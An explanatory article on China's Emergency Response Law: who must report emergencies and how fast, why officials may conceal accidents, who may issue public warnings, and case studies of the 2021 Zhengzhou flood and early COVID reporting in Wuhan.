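Suppose a tank starts to leak at a chemical plant. Under Article 78 of the Emergency Response Law, the company must rescue people, contain the danger and, at the same time, report to the county government. Article 60 also requires anyone who discovers an emergency, or abnormal signs that one may be coming, to report it immediately to the local government, the responsible department or a designated professional body. Under the Overall Plan, a neighbor who notices the leak can call 110, the police number.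 Whoever receives the report must immediately verify it or, if it belongs to another office, pass it on.

The county reports the leak upward through two channels. The county government reports to the city at once under Article 17. Under Article 61, the county's environmental department reports to the environmental department above it and also informs other departments of the county government. The city should therefore hear of the leak twice, and the same happens at each level above.

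Article 17 also allows a county to bypass the city and report to the province or higher when "necessary" (越级上报, skip-level reporting). Where "conditions" permit, the county must use direct network reporting (网络直报), an online system that higher levels can see at once, or automatic rapid reporting (自动速报), in which instruments send the data. The National People's Congress Standing Committee repeated this wording in Article 64 for warnings and in Article 69 for social safety events, without defining either condition. Because skipping a level is optional, a county official breaks no rule by reporting only to the city, and may have to explain himself to the city's leaders if he bypasses them.

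Article 60 does not let private citizens or company engineers bypass the local authorities in the same way. They can use Article 9 to complain about officials who neglect their emergency duties. The government or department that receives the complaint must investigate, tell the complainant the result and keep the complainant's identity confidential. But a complaint is about an official's conduct, and it may come too late to help with the emergency.

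Some reports are due before any serious harm has occurred. Article 62 requires local governments at county level and above to analyze signs of danger. If they believe that a major or especially major emergency may occur, they must immediately report to a higher government and inform the local garrison and any neighboring areas at risk. Section 3.3.1 of the Overall Plan applies the same test to events that have already begun, regardless of their current grade.

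The leak may have injured nobody so far. But if a shift in the wind could force 50,000 people out of their homes, enough to make the incident especially major, the county must report it without waiting for them to leave. Under the rule in section 3.3.1, officials cannot justify their failure to report by saying the event was still minor. They can still argue that they did not expect it to grow, which is much harder to disprove.

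### Time limits

The law requires reports "immediately" but sets no limit in hours. The 2005 overall plan allowed at most four hours for a major or especially major emergency, but its 2025 replacement has no such figure. Specific limits appear in local rules and in rules for particular fields.

For workplace accidents, the former State Administration of Work Safety set time limits for companies to report in its *生产安全事故信息报告和处置办法* (2009). The Ministry of Environmental Protection's *Sudden Environmental Incident Information Reporting Measures* (2011) cover pollution. Local governments also set time limits for emergencies of every kind, as in Shanghai's *上海市突发事件信息报告工作管理办法* (2014) and a notice from Jincheng, Shanxi, *关于进一步加强全市突发事件信息报送工作的通知* (2023). Jincheng based its notice on provincial requirements and on rules from the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council.

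| Rules | Who reports | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace accidents, national | Company | Any accident | 1 hour, to the county regulator |
| | Company | Significant or worse | 1 hour, to the provincial regulator as well |
| Environmental incidents, national | City or county environmental department | Ordinary or significant | 4 hours, to its own government and the department one level up |
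| | City or county environmental department | Major or especially major | 2 hours, to its own government and the provincial department, with a simultaneous report to the ministry |
| Shanghai | District governments and city departments | Listed emergencies, including any with one death or three injuries | 30 minutes orally and 1 hour in writing, to the city government |
| Jincheng | Local governments and departments | Ordinary | 1 hour, to the city |
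| | Local governments and departments | Significant or worse, or grade still unclear | 30 minutes by phone and 1 hour in writing, to the city |
| | County and township duty offices | Major | 30 minutes, directly to the province |

The 2007 regulation on workplace accidents gives a company one hour to report an accident and each level of government up to two hours to pass the report on. If the company, county, city and province all use their full time, the national regulator hears of the accident after seven hours, even though everyone met their deadline. The 2009 measures allow a company to avoid this delay by reporting a major or especially major accident directly to the national regulator.

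Jincheng deals with the delay by requiring skip-level reporting. After a major emergency, county and township duty offices must phone the province at the same time as they inform their own leaders. Jincheng's notice also treats an event of unclear grade as at least significant, so an official does not get more time to report by saying it is too early to judge.

Jincheng counts a county's 30-minute reporting deadline from when the emergency happens, even if no official has heard of it yet. The notice tells companies to report "at the first moment", but the national measures give a company's head an hour after learning of an accident. A county could therefore miss its deadline while the company was still within its own. An official might then be tempted to change the time of the accident to make a late report look punctual. China Daily's *Two officials falsified time of Huize mine accident*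 (2026) reported a case of officials falsifying an accident's time in October 2026, although officials may have other motives for doing so.

The environmental rules apply once a department discovers or learns of an incident. It must first verify the information and make a preliminary judgment of the incident's grade. This avoids the problem in Jincheng but gives a reluctant department a way to delay reporting. Shanghai's sensible answer to the same problem is to report facts quickly and causes cautiously, so that the first report can go up before anyone has decided who was at fault.

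Officials should correct the first report in later ones. Jincheng requires an update at least once a day for a significant emergency and every four hours for a major one, or every two hours in special circumstances. Any change in the number of dead or injured requires an immediate update. Cyber incidents have separate deadlines.

### The bans and the penalties

Article 61 requires reports to be timely, objective and true. It forbids anyone with a duty to report from doing so late (迟报), giving false information (谎报), concealing information (瞒报) or leaving it out (漏报). They also may not obstruct another person's report or tell someone else to report late, lie or conceal information. Hou Xiaoguang, an official at the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, said the revised law clarifies the rules on reporting and releasing information (Jiang, 2024, *New law aims to ensure timely, accurate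 reporting on emergencies*). The Overall Plan applies the four bans to local Party committees as well as governments and forbids both to suppress or obstruct urgent reports. It therefore covers the local Party secretary, who is best placed to stop a report.

Under Article 95, leaders and other officials who break these rules face disciplinary action (处分), which ranges from a warning to dismissal. The disciplinary body must weigh the cause and consequences of the emergency, how officials responded, and how far the individual was at fault. Article 102 adds criminal liability if the conduct is a crime.

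Article 95 punishes late, false or concealed reports only if they "caused consequences" (造成后果的). Read literally, this means an official who hides a near miss breaks Article 61 but may escape discipline under Article 95. Near misses are often the least harmful way to learn about a hazard, but this wording does little to deter officials from hiding them.

Article 96 sets fines for companies and other organizations, usually 50,000 to 200,000 yuan and up to 1 million yuan in especially serious cases. A company can be fined, for example, if it leaves a known hazard in place and this leads to a significant or worse emergency. The article does not list failure to report as a ground for a fine. The 2007 regulation penalizes that failure for workplace accidents, but for other emergencies a company can be penalized only if another law provides for it.

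Article 95 can also discourage officials from reporting. They face discipline for concealing an emergency, but also for failing to take required preventive measures when that failure leads to one. An honest report can therefore be the first evidence against the official who sends it.

### Why an official might stay silent

Chinese authorities quickly punish large numbers of people for accidents. On May 22, 2026, a gas explosion at the Liushenyu coal mine in Qinyuan county, Shanxi, killed 82 people, left two missing and injured 128, according to Global Times' *Three local emergency management officials placed under investigation after Shanxi coal mine blast killed 82* (2026). By June 3, the authorities were investigating the county's Party chief, Zhao Yongjin, who had inspected the mine a few months earlier, according to Zhang's *In China's coal country, party chief called to account after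 fatal safety failures* (2026). Four days later, the city's disciplinary authority announced that it was investigating the head of the county's emergency management bureau and two officials in the bureau's enforcement team.

Many people can be held accountable for smaller accidents too. In July 2025, six people died at a China National Gold Group plant in Inner Mongolia, a death toll that made the accident only "significant". Investigators recommended holding 42 people accountable, according to *Probes expose safety failures behind two deadly incidents* (Yuan, Li and Deng, 2025).

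An official who reports an accident that few others know about can expect a penalty A for having let it happen. If he hides it, he faces no penalty unless someone finds out, in which case he faces A plus a further penalty C for the concealment. If the chance of discovery is p, his expected penalty for hiding the accident is p × (A + C). From a purely selfish point of view, he does better to hide it whenever p is less than A ÷ (A + C).

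Under the 2007 regulation as issued, a company's fine for an ordinary accident is at most 200,000 yuan, and its fine for concealing one is at least 1 million. If a company caught hiding an accident has to pay both, concealment saves money on average only when the chance of discovery is below about 17 percent. For an especially major accident, each fine can reach 5 million yuan, which raises the break-even point to 50 percent. The fines alone therefore deter concealment least for the worst accidents, although accidents on that scale are also harder to hide.

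Harsher punishment for accidents gives officials more reason to prevent them. But once an accident has happened, it also gives them more reason to hide it, unless the penalty for concealment or the chance of discovery rises too. Leniency toward officials who report promptly would have the opposite effect.

In practice, an official has reasons both to report and to stay silent. Reporting may bring rescuers who limit the damage, and a hidden danger may grow until nobody can hide it. But the official may hope that the problem will go away, and a false alarm can do harm too. His superiors face the same choice. City leaders who pass on a county's bad news may be the next to come under investigation, so Beijing cannot always rely on them to look for it, as the concealed deaths in Zhengzhou showed.

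### Evidence from the "death ceilings"

It is hard to measure how often officials conceal accidents, because successful concealment leaves no record. The best-known evidence comes from a program under which, from 2004, the central government set each province a yearly "death ceiling" for accidents. This gave provincial officials an unusually precise reason to keep numbers down. In an interview with the American Economic Association, the economist Raymond Fisman gave the example of a province with a ceiling of 1,300 workplace deaths. Reaching the ceiling would not hurt its leaders' chances of promotion, but with one more death they would probably not advance.

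*The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), by Fisman and Yongxiang Wang, compares reported deaths with the program's ceilings, using quarterly provincial figures from the *People's Daily* for 2005 to 2012 and unpublished figures from the safety regulator. On paper, the program succeeded. Reported deaths fell by about 45 percent over the period, roughly what the provinces needed to meet their targets. Fisman summed up the response as hitting whatever number was set.

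Accidents are partly a matter of luck, so even a well-run province should sometimes end a year slightly above its ceiling. But Fisman and Wang found a sharp break at the ceiling, with many totals just below it and few just above, which they took as a sign of manipulation. Some of the pattern could be real, since a province near its ceiling might shut dangerous mines for the last weeks of the year. Such efforts seem unlikely to explain all of so sharp a break, but the totals alone can't show how much of it came from false reports.

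Provincial leaders compete for promotion, so each has an interest in exposing a rival's false figures. In *Where Are the Missing Dead?*, the political scientist Liu (2023) treated road accidents as visible to such rivals and accidents in other sectors as much easier to hide. If the ceilings led to false reports, reported deaths should have fallen mainly in those other sectors.

The data covered 13,350 fatal accidents between July 2000 and December 2005. Liu used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in provinces affected by the policy with the change in a comparison group. After the ceilings, reported deaths fell by 33.8 percent and reported accidents by 29.4 percent relative to that group. The whole decline came from sectors that rivals could not easily monitor. Results in Liu's online appendix (2023) imply that reported deaths from non-road accidents fell by about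 42 percent. The estimate for road deaths was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Liu also looked at accidents with exactly two or three deaths, because three is the threshold for a "significant" accident under the later 2007 regulation. If officials had mainly removed one death from accidents that killed three people, accidents with two deaths should have become more common. Instead, accidents with three deaths fell by about 44 percent, and the estimate for those with two was also negative, though imprecise. If officials were falsifying the figures, they were probably leaving out whole accidents more often than underreporting the deaths in them.

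Liu does not observe any concealed accident directly, and a real improvement in mine safety would also reduce non-road deaths. The results are less stable when Liu divides the data more finely. City-level figures show a fall in non-road deaths of about 32 percent. Monthly provincial figures show a fall of about 16 percent, which is only borderline significant, and almost no effect on total deaths. Liu suggests that gaps in the data may be responsible, as 21 percent of the province-months had no recorded accident. The dataset also contained fewer deaths for 2005 than Fisman and Wang's. Together, the two studies are good evidence that many officials falsified accident figures in the 2000s, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how many deaths they hid.

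### Whether concealment has become rarer

Central inspections, phone cameras and the counties' direct entry of accidents since 2016 make discovery more likely than it was then, so p in the calculation above has risen. Liu's finding that officials report more honestly when others can watch them suggests that this should help.

According to official figures reported by Huanqiu, workplace accidents fell by 9.4 percent and deaths by 7.7 percent in 2025, after deaths dropped below 20,000 for the first time in 2024. Inspectors also found serious hazards far more often, at 87.7 per thousand inspections compared with 4.9 at the start of 2024. This increase is consistent with closer supervision, but it does not measure hidden accidents. The fall in deaths is weaker evidence, because better concealment would also lower the reported number.

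More convincing evidence might resemble the data on air pollution. Greenstone, He, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied Chinese cities that switched to automatic air monitoring on different dates. Reported concentrations of PM10 (particles in the air) rose by 35 percent immediately after the switch and stayed higher. The earlier readings had probably been too low, since the air had not suddenly become dirtier.

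If direct reporting exposed hidden accidents in the same way, the number of reported accidents should have jumped when it began, before any real safety improvements reduced it. The accident system is harder to study because it started nationwide on a single date, so researchers cannot compare counties that had it with counties that did not. Counties can also leave accidents out of their reports, whereas air monitors record pollution automatically. China's disease reporting system also sent reports directly to the central government, but it did not prevent the failure in Wuhan.

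A better test would be to compare the official accident list with independent records of deaths and injuries in each county, such as hospital admissions, cremation records and work injury claims. If concealment has become rarer, the gap between these records and the official count should have narrowed since 2016, and reported death tolls should no longer cluster just below the thresholds of 3, 10 and 30. Investigators could also publish how each concealed accident came to light, how long that took, and the number of inspections, since a fall in discovered cases would mean little if inspectors had stopped looking.

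## Who may issue a public warning

When a chemical tank leaks, warning the people who live downwind is a separate step from the county's report to the city. Articles 63 to 70 of the Emergency Response Law cover public warnings, and who may issue one depends heavily on the hazard.

### The alert and the warning period

Under Article 64, local governments from the county level up must issue an alert (警报) when a natural disaster, accident or public health emergency is about to happen or has become more likely. They also declare that the area has entered a warning period (预警期), which obliges them to take precautions. A county reports the alert to the city "at the same time" (同时) as issuing it, so under the general rule it does not have to wait for permission.

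But governments may issue alerts only within the powers and procedures set by other laws, administrative regulations and the State Council. In effect, a law on a particular hazard can take away the general power to issue warnings that the National People's Congress Standing Committee gave counties. Before issuing a warning, a county head has to know whether such a law reserves it for someone else. An official who is unsure has a reason to wait and a fairly good defense for doing so, because Article 95 punishes failure to issue an alert only if the rules required one and harm followed.

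Under the Overall Plan, a government may issue warnings itself or authorize a department or command headquarters to do so. Responsibility can be divided by type of hazard. In an undated draft regulation from Shenzhen, a large southern city, the weather observatory issues most warnings of weather hazards alone. It issues landslide warnings jointly with the planning and natural resources department, and forest fire warnings jointly with the emergency management department.

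Article 65 requires broadcasters, newspapers, internet services and telecom operators to carry official warnings quickly and free of charge. Shenzhen's draft gives television, radio and telecom companies 15 minutes to do so. China set up a national warning center in 2015, according to *我国国家预警发布系统（NEWRES）与美国综合警报系统（IPAWS）的对比分析* (宋, 曹 and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes the goal as making the first voice people hear the authoritative one, and says this still urgently needed work. Under the Overall Plan, officials are to use gongs and whistles or knock on doors to warn people whom a text message may not reach, such as residents of remote villages or anyone asleep.

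### What each color allows

The measures that Article 66 sets out for a blue or yellow alert mostly concern information, and none restricts what residents may do. They include regular public forecasts, safety advice and a telephone number for help. Governments must also "manage" (管理) news coverage of the forecasts, which could mean anything from holding briefings to restricting what journalists report.

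Orange and red alerts add the powers in Article 67. Besides evacuating people and closing dangerous places, a government can then limit activities in public places that could make the harm worse, prepare shelters and quarantine sites, guard important facilities and protect the supply of water and power.

A city under a red alert needs to take only one measure, so it could comply by putting rescue crews on standby while its schools, offices and subway stayed open. The Overall Plan adds staggered working hours and the suspension of classes, business, production and transport, but only "when necessary", so even at the highest alert level somebody still has to decide that closing the city is necessary.

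Article 10 requires emergency measures to be proportionate to the possible harm, and officials with several options should choose one that does less damage to people's rights. This is a sensible limit on emergency powers, but it also gives a cautious official a reason to wait. If he acts on the threat of a storm that then misses the city, critics can use the article against him.

The alert color limits only what a government does before a disaster. Once a disaster has happened, the government in charge can use its Article 73 powers whatever the earlier alert was. If the danger passes or the facts show that nothing will happen, Article 70 requires the government that issued the alert to cancel it immediately and lift the measures.

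As written, the law favors warning too early over warning too late, because Article 95 has no separate ground for punishing a false alarm raised in good faith. But a needless shutdown costs workers wages and businesses sales, and people may ignore the next alert. Officials who order an evacuation also struggle to prove afterwards that it saved anyone.

### No alerts for social safety incidents

The warning system does not cover the fourth kind of emergency, social safety incidents such as riots and terrorist attacks. Article 69 provides only for reporting these incidents to higher authorities, even before they start, and the law does not require any government to issue an alert about them.

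The law gives no reason for the difference. A public alert could tip off people planning an attack or draw a bigger crowd to a protest, and the leadership may also not want county officials announcing unrest. Article 7 still requires governments to promptly publish information about all four kinds of emergency, so the police can tell people to stay away from a street where an attack is under way. But residents have no general right under this law to be told of the danger in advance.

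The Overall Plan has no specific rule for an emergency whose category depends on an unknown cause. If dozens of people fall ill after drinking tap water, for example, the cause may be a leaking pipe or deliberate poisoning. The plan lists mass poisoning under public health and crime under social safety. The safest reading is that officials should warn residents about the water first and settle the category later. The plan supports this reading because it requires officials to handle overlapping emergencies as a whole.

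### Weather warnings

Weather is the simplest case. Under Article 22 of the Meteorology Law, which the National People's Congress Standing Committee last amended in 2016, only the official weather stations may issue public forecasts and severe-weather warnings. The article does not require them to get a mayor's approval. Other departments' stations may produce specialized forecasts only for use within their own systems.

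Media outlets must use current information from the official stations and name the station and the time of issue. Anyone who illegally publishes a public forecast or warning, and any media outlet that uses another source, can be fined up to 50,000 yuan. Station staff face discipline if their negligence leads to a serious error, whether they miss a storm or forecast it wrongly.

A weather station can announce a dangerous storm but cannot order a school to close. Article 29 leaves protective measures to the local government, using information from the weather authorities, so both bodies have to act before a weather warning changes what people are told to do.

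### Earthquake forecasts

Rules on earthquake forecasts are much stricter. The 2008 earthquake law, also passed by the National People's Congress Standing Committee, allows only the State Council and provincial governments to publish them. The State Council's 1998 forecasting regulations specify who may publish each type of forecast.

| Forecast | Period covered | Who may publish it |
|---|---|---|
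| Long-term | Next 10 years | State Council for the whole country, provinces for their own territory |
| Medium-term | Next one or two years | State Council for the whole country, provinces for their own territory |
| Short-term | Next 3 months | Provinces |
| Imminent | Next 10 days | Provinces; in urgent cases a city or county, for the next 48 hours |

As an exception, a city or county government can issue an imminent earthquake forecast, but only where the province's short-term forecast is already in effect and clear signs of an imminent earthquake appear. It must report to the province and the national earthquake authority at the same time. For Beijing, the State Council must approve short-term and imminent forecasts before the city publishes them.

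Experts review an earthquake forecast before it reaches the government that would publish it. They consider both the science and the social and economic effects of publication, so they could advise against publishing a plausible forecast because of the disruption an announcement would cause. In an emergency, a province's earthquake agency can skip the review and take a forecast straight to the provincial government.

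A private researcher who expects an earthquake must send the prediction in writing to the authorities, who must register it and give a receipt. The researcher may publish work on long- and medium-term trends and discuss it with other academics, but may not spread a specific prediction to the public. The police can punish anyone who does so if their conduct also breaches public security law.

These limits exist in large part because earthquake prediction is unreliable. Chinese authorities evacuated people before the Haicheng earthquake of 1975, which saved lives, but experts still disagree about whether the prediction was valid. The geologist Li Ping told Beijing Review (2013) that frequent foreshocks preceded the Haicheng earthquake but not the Tangshan earthquake the following year. He added that the ground measurements behind the Haicheng prediction were within the margin of error. Weather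 forecasters, by contrast, can check their forecasts against the actual weather every day.

The ban applies even to a prediction that comes true. According to the South China Morning Post's *Yunnan authorities say accurate earthquake forecast ‘broke the law’*, a private group posted on the social network Weibo that the southwestern province of Yunnan would probably have a magnitude 5.0 earthquake within 72 hours. Three days later, an earthquake of that size destroyed 493 houses and injured 14 people in one of the places the group had marked. Zhang Junwei, a spokesman for the provincial earthquake administration, responded that all private predictions broke the law.

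One success is weak evidence that the group could predict earthquakes, especially since it had circled three areas on its map. But it illustrates the tradeoff in the ban, which protects the public from many false alarms and would also delay true ones if anyone outside the official system learned to predict earthquakes reliably. Infectious disease outbreaks and cyber incidents each have their own rules on who may announce them.

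### Informing the public after an event

Governments also have a duty, separate from warning, to inform the public once an emergency has happened. This release of information (信息发布) covers what has happened and what the government is doing about it. A warning concerns harm that people may still avoid, has a color and starts a warning period. People may need both at once in a flood or an epidemic that is still spreading.

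The Overall Plan requires local Party committees, governments and departments to publish brief information promptly, then the first verified facts and the measures taken. If a major or especially major emergency causes heavy casualties or has a large effect on society, the province or the central department leading the response releases the information. In a national response, the national headquarters organizes the release, or the Party's Central Propaganda Department does so with the lead department.

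The first press conference should "generally" take place within 24 hours, but the plan does not specify when that period begins. If it begins with the event itself, the press conference held about 30 hours after the 2022 Guangxi plane crash would miss the current target, unless officials had held an earlier one.

A press conference within 24 hours may be soon enough to explain a crash, but that is far too late to tell people to leave a valley before a flood, so officials cannot treat it as a substitute for an alert. The rules on who speaks also risk delaying the first announcement. A county is supposed to publish brief information quickly, but its leaders may hesitate if they think the event will turn out to be major and the province will want to announce it.

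### People who speak first

Article 7 forbids anyone to fabricate or deliberately spread false information about an emergency. If false or incomplete information could disturb social stability or economic order, the government must promptly publish accurate information. Under Article 97, the penalties for violations start with a warning and an order to correct the information. If the consequences are serious, the authorities can suspend a business or revoke its license, and public employees directly responsible also face discipline.

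These penalties apply to people who invent and spread false information or who spread information they know is false. They do not cover honest mistakes. For example, a doctor who tells colleagues in a chat group that several patients have the same unexplained illness, and suggests the wrong cause, has not violated Article 97 if she believed what she wrote.

Someone who gives a true warning about an illness may still get into trouble, because the local government usually makes the first judgment about what is false, and it may be the same government that failed to notice the illness. Article 102 also leaves police and criminal penalties to other laws, so a person who is safe under Article 97 may still be punished under those laws. Sharing true but incomplete information is not an offense under Article 97, although Article 7 treats such information as something for the government to clarify.

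An engineer at a chemical plant has more freedom to warn people near the danger. When an accident happens, Article 78 requires the company to evacuate threatened people and mark the dangerous area without waiting for a government alert. Before an accident, Article 60 requires the engineer to report abnormal signs to the authorities. It doesn't forbid him to tell the neighbors, but it doesn't protect him if he does. Confidentiality under Article 9 covers people who complain to the government, but not people who post the same facts online.

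Article 8 directs governments to support news coverage and "supervision by public opinion" (舆论监督), the usual Chinese term for critical reporting. According to Jiang, the legislative official Hou Xiaoguang highlighted this support when the law passed. The article also requires coverage to be timely, accurate, objective and impartial. A reporter who has two witnesses but no official confirmation may be unable to publish promptly and still show that the story is accurate. A reporter covering an approaching storm must also use the official forecast.

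The general law therefore leaves some room for an honest early warning, but offers little protection to the person who gives it. Stricter laws on specific hazards leave less room, as the Yunnan case showed.

### The Zhengzhou flood

The July 2021 flood in Zhengzhou tested the official warning system under the 2007 version of the Emergency Response Law. Weather was the simplest case because nobody doubted who could issue a warning. On July 20, Zhengzhou's national weather station recorded 624.1 millimeters of rain, almost as much as the city usually gets in a year. Between 16:00 and 17:00, 201.9 millimeters fell at one location, an hourly record for mainland China.

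The weather service had been issuing red warnings before that hour, but the city was slow to mobilize. The next day's *Zhengzhou Daily* gave the times when the city's flood headquarters raised its response level. The other times come from the State Council's investigation and Sixth Tone's *Officials ‘Deliberately’ Hid Deaths During Henan Floods, Report Finds*.

| Time on July 20 | Event |
|---|---|
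| 11:00 | The city raises its flood response from Level IV to Level II |
| 13:00 to 15:00 | More than 90 percent of the 251 deaths and disappearances in the four hill towns occur |
| 16:01 | The weather service issues its fifth red warning |
| 16:16 | Officials close the Jingguang North Road tunnel, with water already pouring in |
| 16:30 | The city starts its Level I response |
| 17:30 | Most of the tunnel is under water |

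By the time the worst flooding hit the hill towns, the city had been at its second-highest response level for at least two hours. Even so, many people went to work as usual, and offices, businesses, tunnels and the subway kept operating. Fourteen people died after floodwater trapped a subway train on Line 5. Six people drowned in the road tunnel, where the water covered 247 cars.

The investigators traced the delay partly to the city's leaders, according to findings published in Zhengzhou Daily. The leaders had assumed that rain in northern China would not be very heavy and that the main danger came from the Yellow River and the reservoirs. They took no decisive action on July 17 and 18, when they could still have prepared. When a serious problem developed at the Changzhuang reservoir, the city did not start a Level I response, even though the rules called for one and the leaders had expected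 danger from the reservoirs.

On the day of the disaster, Zhengzhou's leaders rushed from one site to another. Some ended up at the same place, others got stuck on the road, and none stayed at the command center to monitor the whole city. The city had four headquarters for floods, urban flooding, weather and landslides, one of which had four offices under it. The investigators found that departments issued warnings separately and that officials confused severe weather forecasts with disaster warnings, which should tell people which areas to leave.

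News outlets did little to close that gap. *气象灾害预警信息传播过程的主要问题与对策* (严 and 何, 2024) quotes the investigation as finding that some media worried about causing panic, and that warnings spread too slowly and incompletely. Some outlets played down the danger. The fear of panic resembles the argument for restricting earthquake forecasts, but here the official forecasters had already decided that people should know.

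It is hard to tell how many lives an earlier response would have saved. The rain far exceeded the city's drainage capacity, and the water in the hills rose very fast. But most of the dead were scattered across the area and going about their normal activities, which suggests that keeping people at home and emptying riverside villages would have helped. In the village of Wangzongdian, where 23 people died or went missing, the investigators named late evacuation as one of the main causes. When water overtopped the Guojiazui reservoir, the authorities evacuated 98,000 people, and the investigators mentioned no deaths there.

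The city then failed to tell its superiors or the public how many people had died. More than a week after the flood, it had reported only 97 deaths to higher authorities, according to Sixth Tone, and provincial and central officials had to press it several times to be more open. The final count for Zhengzhou was 380 dead and missing. Concealment accounts for part of the gap. Investigators found that officials had "deliberately obstructed" the reporting of deaths and disappearances (Caixin, *Zhengzhou Officials ‘Deliberately Obstructed’ Reporting of Deaths, Disappearances in Flooding, Report Finds*, 2022).

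Caixin's opinion piece *The Zhengzhou Disaster Cover-Up Spotlights a Longstanding Reflex* (2022) argued that Zhengzhou was one case of systematic underreporting by local authorities. The studies of the death ceilings make this plausible, but one flood can't establish it. The concealment hid for a time how badly the late response had turned out, but it did not cause the deaths on July 20.

The central authorities gave Xu Liyi, the city's Party secretary, a serious Party warning and demoted him. Henan punished the mayor in the same way and removed a deputy mayor from his posts. In all, the province's disciplinary authorities took action against 89 officials, and the police arrested eight people from companies.

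The State Council's inquiry is the best available account, but the Henan provincial government and the China Meteorological Administration took part in it, and their own conduct on the day also mattered. The inquiry put most of the blame on Zhengzhou and the levels of government below it. Their participation is a reason for some caution about how the inquiry divided the blame, though not for doubting the times in the table.

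The investigators recommended that suspending gatherings, classes and business be compulsory when the rules call for it. Neither the Overall Plan of 2025 nor the revised law makes it compulsory. A mayor who receives a fifth red warning today still has to decide whether to shut the city down, unless the city's own plan makes closures automatic.

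## What failed in Wuhan between December 2019 and January 2020

The official warning in Wuhan came late, whereas in Zhengzhou a year and a half later, the weather service issued red warnings but the city was slow to act on them. Doctors in Wuhan suspected an infectious disease by December 27, 2019, and health officials in Beijing knew about the cases by December 31. But no Chinese authority publicly confirmed that the new pneumonia was spreading from person to person until January 20, 2020, three days before the lockdown.

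Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province, had 11.2 million people. Its health agency, the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission, answered to both the city government and the provincial health commission, which came under the National Health Commission in Beijing. A second chain of disease control centers (CDCs) ran from the city's districts up to the China CDC. Most of the chronology comes from two accounts from the spring of 2020. *COVID-19 and China*, from the Congressional Research Service, assembles public reporting for the US Congress, and *China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days*, from the Associated Press, draws on leaked internal documents.

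### The first reports

On December 24, doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital sent fluid from the lungs of a 65-year-old pneumonia patient to a private genomics company. The company called on December 27 to say it had found a new coronavirus, from the same family as the SARS virus. The same day, Zhang Jixian, a respiratory specialist at another hospital, told her supervisors that three members of one family had unexplained pneumonia. She thought three relatives were unlikely to fall ill at the same time unless the disease was infectious. Her hospital notified the district CDC.

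The city's CDC organized a team to investigate on December 29. On December 31, the city's health commission alerted the National Health Commission and the China CDC, so the news took four days to get from Zhang's hospital to Beijing.

The online disease reporting system that China built after SARS should have let the report reach Beijing almost instantly. Doctors could use it for a disease that nobody had identified by filing cases as pneumonia of unknown cause. If Zhang's hospital had done so, officials in Beijing could have seen the family cluster on December 27.

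Wuhan's health commission instead collected the information through notices to hospitals. At 3:10 p.m. on December 30, it sent an "urgent notice" asking them to count the past week's cases and email the figures to the commission by 4 p.m. A second notice that evening told them to report further cases to the district CDCs and the commission. According to Chinese media reports cited by the Associated Press, hospital staff also had to go to their supervisors before sending information higher. The reporting system was designed to bypass local officials, but it was therefore useful only after those officials had agreed to a report.

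This did limited damage in December, because the commission told Beijing about the outbreak anyway. It did more damage in January, when Beijing knew about the outbreak but needed steady reports of new cases to see whether it was spreading.

### The doctors who spoke first

On the afternoon of December 30, Ai Fen, head of emergency medicine at Wuhan Central Hospital, read a laboratory report that identified SARS in one of the hospital's patients. She told the departments responsible for public health and infectious disease. She also circled the finding in red and sent a picture of it to a former classmate and a group of colleagues to remind them to protect themselves.

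The picture reached Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist at the same hospital who did not know Ai personally. At 5:43 p.m. he told his medical school classmates in a private group on the messaging app WeChat that there were seven confirmed SARS cases from the Huanan Seafood Market. The laboratory had mistaken the patient's new coronavirus for SARS, so Li named the wrong disease, though he was right about the danger.

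Both commission notices leaked online within minutes, and Chinese news organizations confirmed the next morning that they were genuine. The commission published its first statement at 1:38 p.m. on December 31, reporting 27 cases, seven of them serious. Early on January 1, the district government closed the market. That evening the police announced that they had "dealt with" eight people for spreading rumors about the outbreak, and national television and the Xinhua news agency repeated the announcement.

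On January 2 a senior hospital official rebuked Ai and told her not to discuss the cases with anyone, including her husband. On January 3 Li signed a letter of reprimand at a police station. It accused him of violating the law on public security penalties by making a false statement that had "severely disturbed social order". The Associated Press describes the eight people as doctors, but the Congressional Research Service could not establish whether Li and Ai were among them.

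The law punished people who "intentionally" disturbed public order by spreading rumors. Li had a laboratory report and a scan of a patient's lungs to support what he wrote, so the charge looks weak even under that law. He died of the disease on February 7, 2020, at 33. Wuhan's police withdrew the reprimand that March, after an investigation by the central government's supervisory commission.

The reprimands probably did more harm by deterring others who heard about them than by silencing the people who received them. Dali Yang of the University of Chicago told the Associated Press that they amounted to the "intimidation of an entire profession." Any doctor in Wuhan who noticed a colleague falling ill the following week had already seen on the news that people who talked could be reprimanded.

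### Two weeks without a new case

The authorities next tightened control over samples and data. Hubei's health commission reportedly ordered genomics companies on January 1 to stop testing samples from Wuhan and to destroy the ones they had. On January 3 the National Health Commission issued a nationwide directive, which reportedly banned institutions from publishing anything about the unknown disease and required laboratories to hand their samples to designated institutes or destroy them. Concern about laboratory accidents could justify the rule on samples, but it hardly justifies the ban on publication.

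The Wuhan Institute of Virology identified the coronavirus on January 2, a week before state media announced the discovery on January 9. The China CDC had the virus's genetic sequence on January 3, according to a paper by its own experts, or on January 7, according to the government's official timeline. Zhang Yong-zhen's team in Shanghai published the first sequence on January 11, and the city's health commission closed his laboratory the next day for unexplained "rectification".

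Meanwhile the official case count in Wuhan stopped rising.

| Announced | Total cases in Wuhan | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| December 31 | 27 | First public statement |
| January 3 | 44 | Police reprimand Li Wenliang |
| January 5 | 59 | Last update for six days |
| January 6 to 10 | No update | The city's people's congress meets |
| January 11 | 41 | Count now limited to cases attributed to the new coronavirus |
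| January 12 to 16 | 41 | Hubei's people's congress meets in Wuhan |
| January 17 | 45 | Hubei's people's congress ends |
| January 19 | 62 | National experts visit Wuhan |
| January 20 | 198 | National experts confirm human transmission |

The drop from 59 to 41 partly reflects the change in what the commission counted. The lack of any increase afterward is much harder to explain medically. The Associated Press found that the China CDC's internal bulletins also recorded no new cases for almost two weeks from January 5, while hundreds of patients were appearing in hospitals in Wuhan and elsewhere.

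One reason was that a patient counted as a case only if a sample tested positive and was also sent to Beijing for sequencing. Two teams of national experts who visited Wuhan in early January narrowed the search further by looking for severe pneumonia in people who had been to the seafood market. This left out mild cases and anyone who had caught the disease from a relative or a patient.

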